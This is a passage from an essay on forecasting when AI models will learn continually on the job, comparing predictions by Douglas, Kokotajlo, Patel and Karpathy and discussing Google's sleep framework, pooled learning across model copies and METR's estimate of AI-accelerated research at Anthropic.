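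The starting point matters much less if we count work instead of years. Suppose AI research effort keeps doubling every three years. The total work done since the clock started then doubles roughly every three years too. If the field needs as much work again as it has already done, the median wait is 2.7 years with a 2017 start and 3.0 years with a 1989 start. Alexander makes a looser version of this point. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for the easy discoveries being made first, and he expects AI systems that do research to make the next wait shorter than Lindy's law implies.

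He also thinks a new paradigm would spread quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. In his view, the labs won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals. A few months seems optimistic for a new architecture, because each candidate would need its own pretraining run. And if the labs do ignore new paradigms while scaling works, most of the growing research effort isn't going into finding one.

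### What each forecast is about

The best-known dated predictions are up to ten years apart, partly because they describe different events:

| Forecaster | When | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas | Around the end of 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Models learn flexibly while in use | 50% by the end of 2028 |
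| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | A model learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI, including agents that can work as employees | About ten years |

Patel has the clearest test. After six months on the job, an AI video editor should understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He pointed out in 2025 that seven years is a long time, since GPT-1 had appeared only seven years earlier. Lindy's law, starting from GPT-1, gives the same median, 2032, though Patel was thinking about how much had changed since then, not about waiting times.

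In December 2025 Patel split his forecast in two. He expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall after 2030. Developers have been increasing the computing power for their largest training runs more than fourfold a year. He thinks shortages of chips, electricity and money will end this growth, and that progress will then depend mostly on better algorithms.

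Karpathy's ten-year estimate comes from an interview with Patel and covers a list of weaknesses in today's agents, of which the lack of continual learning is only one. He could be right about the decade even if somebody solved continual learning in 2027. Transformer also quotes him as saying the solution is "three or four or five" big papers away, which doesn't give a date. The recent landmarks on Alexander's list came in 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, about 4.7 years apart on average. At that pace, three to five more would take 14 to 23 years. At the two-year gap between the last two, they would take six to ten years, and several groups working at once might need less.

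### How Douglas's forecast has turned out

Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so the result depends on the definition we choose. A weak definition would require only that commercial products improve through use after release, whether in notes or in weights, even if people still ran the process. A strict one would require a deployed frontier model to get steadily better at a particular customer's job from its own experience, and to keep the gains without losing other abilities.

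By early December 2026, several products met the weak definition. Cursor's Composer was learning from its users' reactions. Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory had opened its retraining platform to the public and that Trajectory's customers included Decagon, Mercor, Nvidia, Harvey and Rogo. Frontier models with frozen weights had also begun to improve at Earthborne Rangers by keeping notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* had made the more modest prediction that learning through notes would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027", which looks about right so far.

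But the weak definition was nearly met before 2026. Cursor was already retraining Tab several times a day in September 2025, and ChatGPT had kept memories since 2024. Few users would call the present state satisfying. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning as still "entirely explicit", meaning that software stores text files and inserts them into the context window. It says Claude's memory regularly brings up something irrelevant, such as how a question about fruit flies bears on the user's job search.

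Under the strict definition, the forecast had not come true by early December. In August, Patel was still writing about continual learning in the future tense. On 2 December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that businesses still had to guide their reasoning models repeatedly, as if they were new employees. To address this, the company sells a second model that learns how an organisation works and rewrites prompts before they reach the frontier model. Devotion's chief scientist, Mark Girolami of the University of Cambridge, thinks the limitation comes mainly from how people design and deploy these systems and is not necessarily a fundamental flaw in their architecture. That would put the product at step 1 or 2 on the four-step scale.

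The closest thing to a strict solution is a research method. In Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October, Behrouz and Mirrokni write that deployed models "remain largely static" and propose giving them an offline phase. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains how it works:

1. While awake, the model takes in new information and holds it in fast, short-term memory.
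2. When it goes to sleep, it stops taking input and switches on small sets of weights that it hasn't used before. Training moves the contents of the short-term memory into these, so the new knowledge doesn't overwrite the old.
3. The system resets the temporary weights to make room for the next day.
4. The model then "dreams". It generates practice examples by mixing knowledge from different subjects, discards the less useful ones, and trains on the rest.

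The model learned to translate one new language after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones. It also recalled details from contexts of up to 10 million tokens, learned facts from documents better than with fine-tuning, and improved at mathematics. The mathematics test used a model with 8 billion weights. None of the four tests resembles months of work in an accounts department, and Google hasn't announced a product that uses the method. The work began before 2026, since a version of the paper was on a peer-review site in September 2025.

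Google's post partly fulfils Patel's prediction that labs would release something called continual learning in 2026, but he had more in mind than a published method. Anthropic could also have a better system that it hasn't announced, in which case Douglas might be right, but nobody outside the company could check.

His miss isn't strong evidence that the problem needs a new paradigm. At the start of 2026, o1 was about 1.3 years old. Under the waiting-time rule, the chance of getting through the year without a solution was 57% if the clock started with o1 and 97% if it started in 1989. Someone who considered the two clocks equally plausible in January should have lowered the probability of the o1 clock from 50% to about 37% after the miss.

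Other forecasts for 2026 were too cautious. A forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence that by early March, her January prediction of how long a software task models could manage looked clearly too low. Progress on tasks with checkable answers exceeded expectations in the same year that learning on the job fell short of what Douglas expected. We would expect this difference if the two need different advances.

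### Learning that wouldn't bring AGI closer

Even successful continual learning might not change when AGI arrives. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasts, argues this from the difference between the two main kinds of training. Pretraining gives a model broad but fairly shallow ability, while RLVR gives it deep and sometimes creative ability, but only in narrow skills for which developers have built training tasks by hand.

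Suppose continual learning arrives as a context that can grow almost without limit, or as a nightly update that adapts a model to the company it works for. Nesov expects this adaptation to be only as deep as pretraining. A model that did a company's accounts would learn its suppliers and software, and the company might need fewer clerks. But the model would not become as good at accounts as RLVR has made models at competition mathematics, because nobody would have built thousands of practice tasks from the details of that one job. Nesov thinks an AGI would have to do something like RLVR for any skill it needed, without people choosing the skills. Someone who didn't expect AGI between 2026 and 2028 therefore has no reason to change their mind when this shallower form of continual learning appears.

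He thinks more computing power could make other methods practical after about 2029. One is to apply reinforcement learning to ordinary text by having a model reason before it predicts each next word and rewarding it for good predictions. A critic replied that developers would improve those predictions more by using the same computing power to train a larger model.

Self-distillation fits Nesov's argument fairly well, since it has worked better for teaching facts and procedures than for changing how a model thinks. Composer, which is trained by reinforcement learning on real work, is a partial exception. Another critic objected that continual learning would let models work on much longer tasks, which would matter for AGI however deep or shallow the learning is.

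Nesov also mentions an indirect effect that could weaken his conclusion. If shallow continual learning earned a lot of money, it could help pay for the enormous training systems that companies want around 2030, and those systems could bring AGI closer even if shallow continual learning itself did not. His argument is therefore most convincing for the next two or three years.

### What many copies could learn together

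Patel expects a much larger effect because models, unlike people, could combine what they learn. A company could run copies of one model in thousands of different jobs, and a developer could merge the copies' experience into a single set of weights. Patel wrote in June 2025 that such a model might effectively become a superintelligence quite rapidly, even if its algorithms didn't improve any further.

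An example from accounting shows why the number of copies matters. Suppose a particular type of fraud turns up once in 10,000 weeks of work. One accountant would see it about once every 190 years. A thousand copies would see it every ten weeks, and a million copies would see it 100 times a week. If the developer could merge their experience, every copy would soon know about the fraud, including those that had never encountered it.

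The example also shows why the benefit shrinks, since the hundredth case in a week teaches much less than the first. Patel made this point about consultants in December 2025, saying that the first thousand copies would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied that many jobs have a long tail of rare situations, and that handling them can determine whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. Both can be true, because extra copies would add little to average performance but still teach the model about the rare cases that keep people employed.

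By August 2026, Patel was putting more weight on the leading company's advantage. The best model would attract the most demanding work and the most feedback, which would make it better still. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February but didn't release it until June. If models learned mainly from deployment, a company that waited that long would lose four months of experience to competitors. He had been less worried in December, when he noted that earlier advantages of this kind, such as having more users, had done little to reduce competition.

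Pooling would speed up progress only after somebody had a method that worked for one customer, and it adds problems. Companies may refuse to share their data, and Patel concedes that merging many separately trained versions may be technically harder than updating one. Greenblatt adds that if learning from little data needs a lot of computing power, even a model that can do it might not improve very fast. So pooled learning is a reason to expect a short gap between a good first version and a far better one, but it is little help in predicting when the first version will come.

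### Whether AI research shortens the wait

Kokotajlo's date for flexible learning is about four years earlier than Patel's, and he told Patel this was their only serious disagreement. He expects models to become better programmers than any person and then take over AI research, after which an advance that intuitively seems due in 2032 would arrive within months.

Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover the algorithm for AGI, which people have been seeking for most of a century. He also argued that if the labs expected to automate their researchers soon, they wouldn't pay to teach models to make PowerPoint slides. The second argument is weak, since slides bring in revenue now and a lab can work on automating research at the same time.

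Events have weakened his first point too. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. So a model that doesn't learn on the job can help solve a problem that had gone unsolved for much longer than AGI has. But continual learning has no such checker, so a researcher who proposes a new method has to train a model, put it to work and see whether it is still improving months later.

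The best evidence on ordinary AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. Between August and October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the current acceleration.

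Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Part of the acceleration may also have another explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025.

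In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much. He adds that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. In May, METR (2026) had judged Claude Opus 4.6 incapable of doing research and development in key areas. So the acceleration has come mostly from people working with AI, a smaller change than Kokotajlo's forecast requires.

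One pair of numbers helps to show what this means for a large problem. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, yet progress only doubled. They may simply have overestimated themselves. But suppose they were right, and that AI made a share s of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Research as a whole would then go faster by a factor of

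1 / (1 − s + s/12)

This comes to 2 when s is about 55%. If AI could speed up only 20% of the work on a new paradigm, because the rest was choosing what to try and waiting for results, the factor would be 1.22, and Alexander's median would fall from nine years to about seven and a half. A factor of 2 would reduce his median to four and a half years and his 25th percentile from three years to 18 months.

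A new training recipe is probably nearer the 55% case, since much of the work is writing code and running experiments on existing models, while a new learning system probably starts nearer the 20% case. AI research should therefore bring forward an engineering solution more than a paradigm shift, at least until models can choose good research directions themselves.

That could change quickly. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without people, less than a year away. Anthropic warned in an amended filing for its share sale, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies have legal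 reasons to list every risk in such a filing, but also commercial reasons not to alarm investors.

Developers may also decide to go more slowly. OpenAI has proposed that labs adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text), and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A limit on loss alone could therefore delay larger pretrained models while still letting developers teach their existing models to learn on the job.
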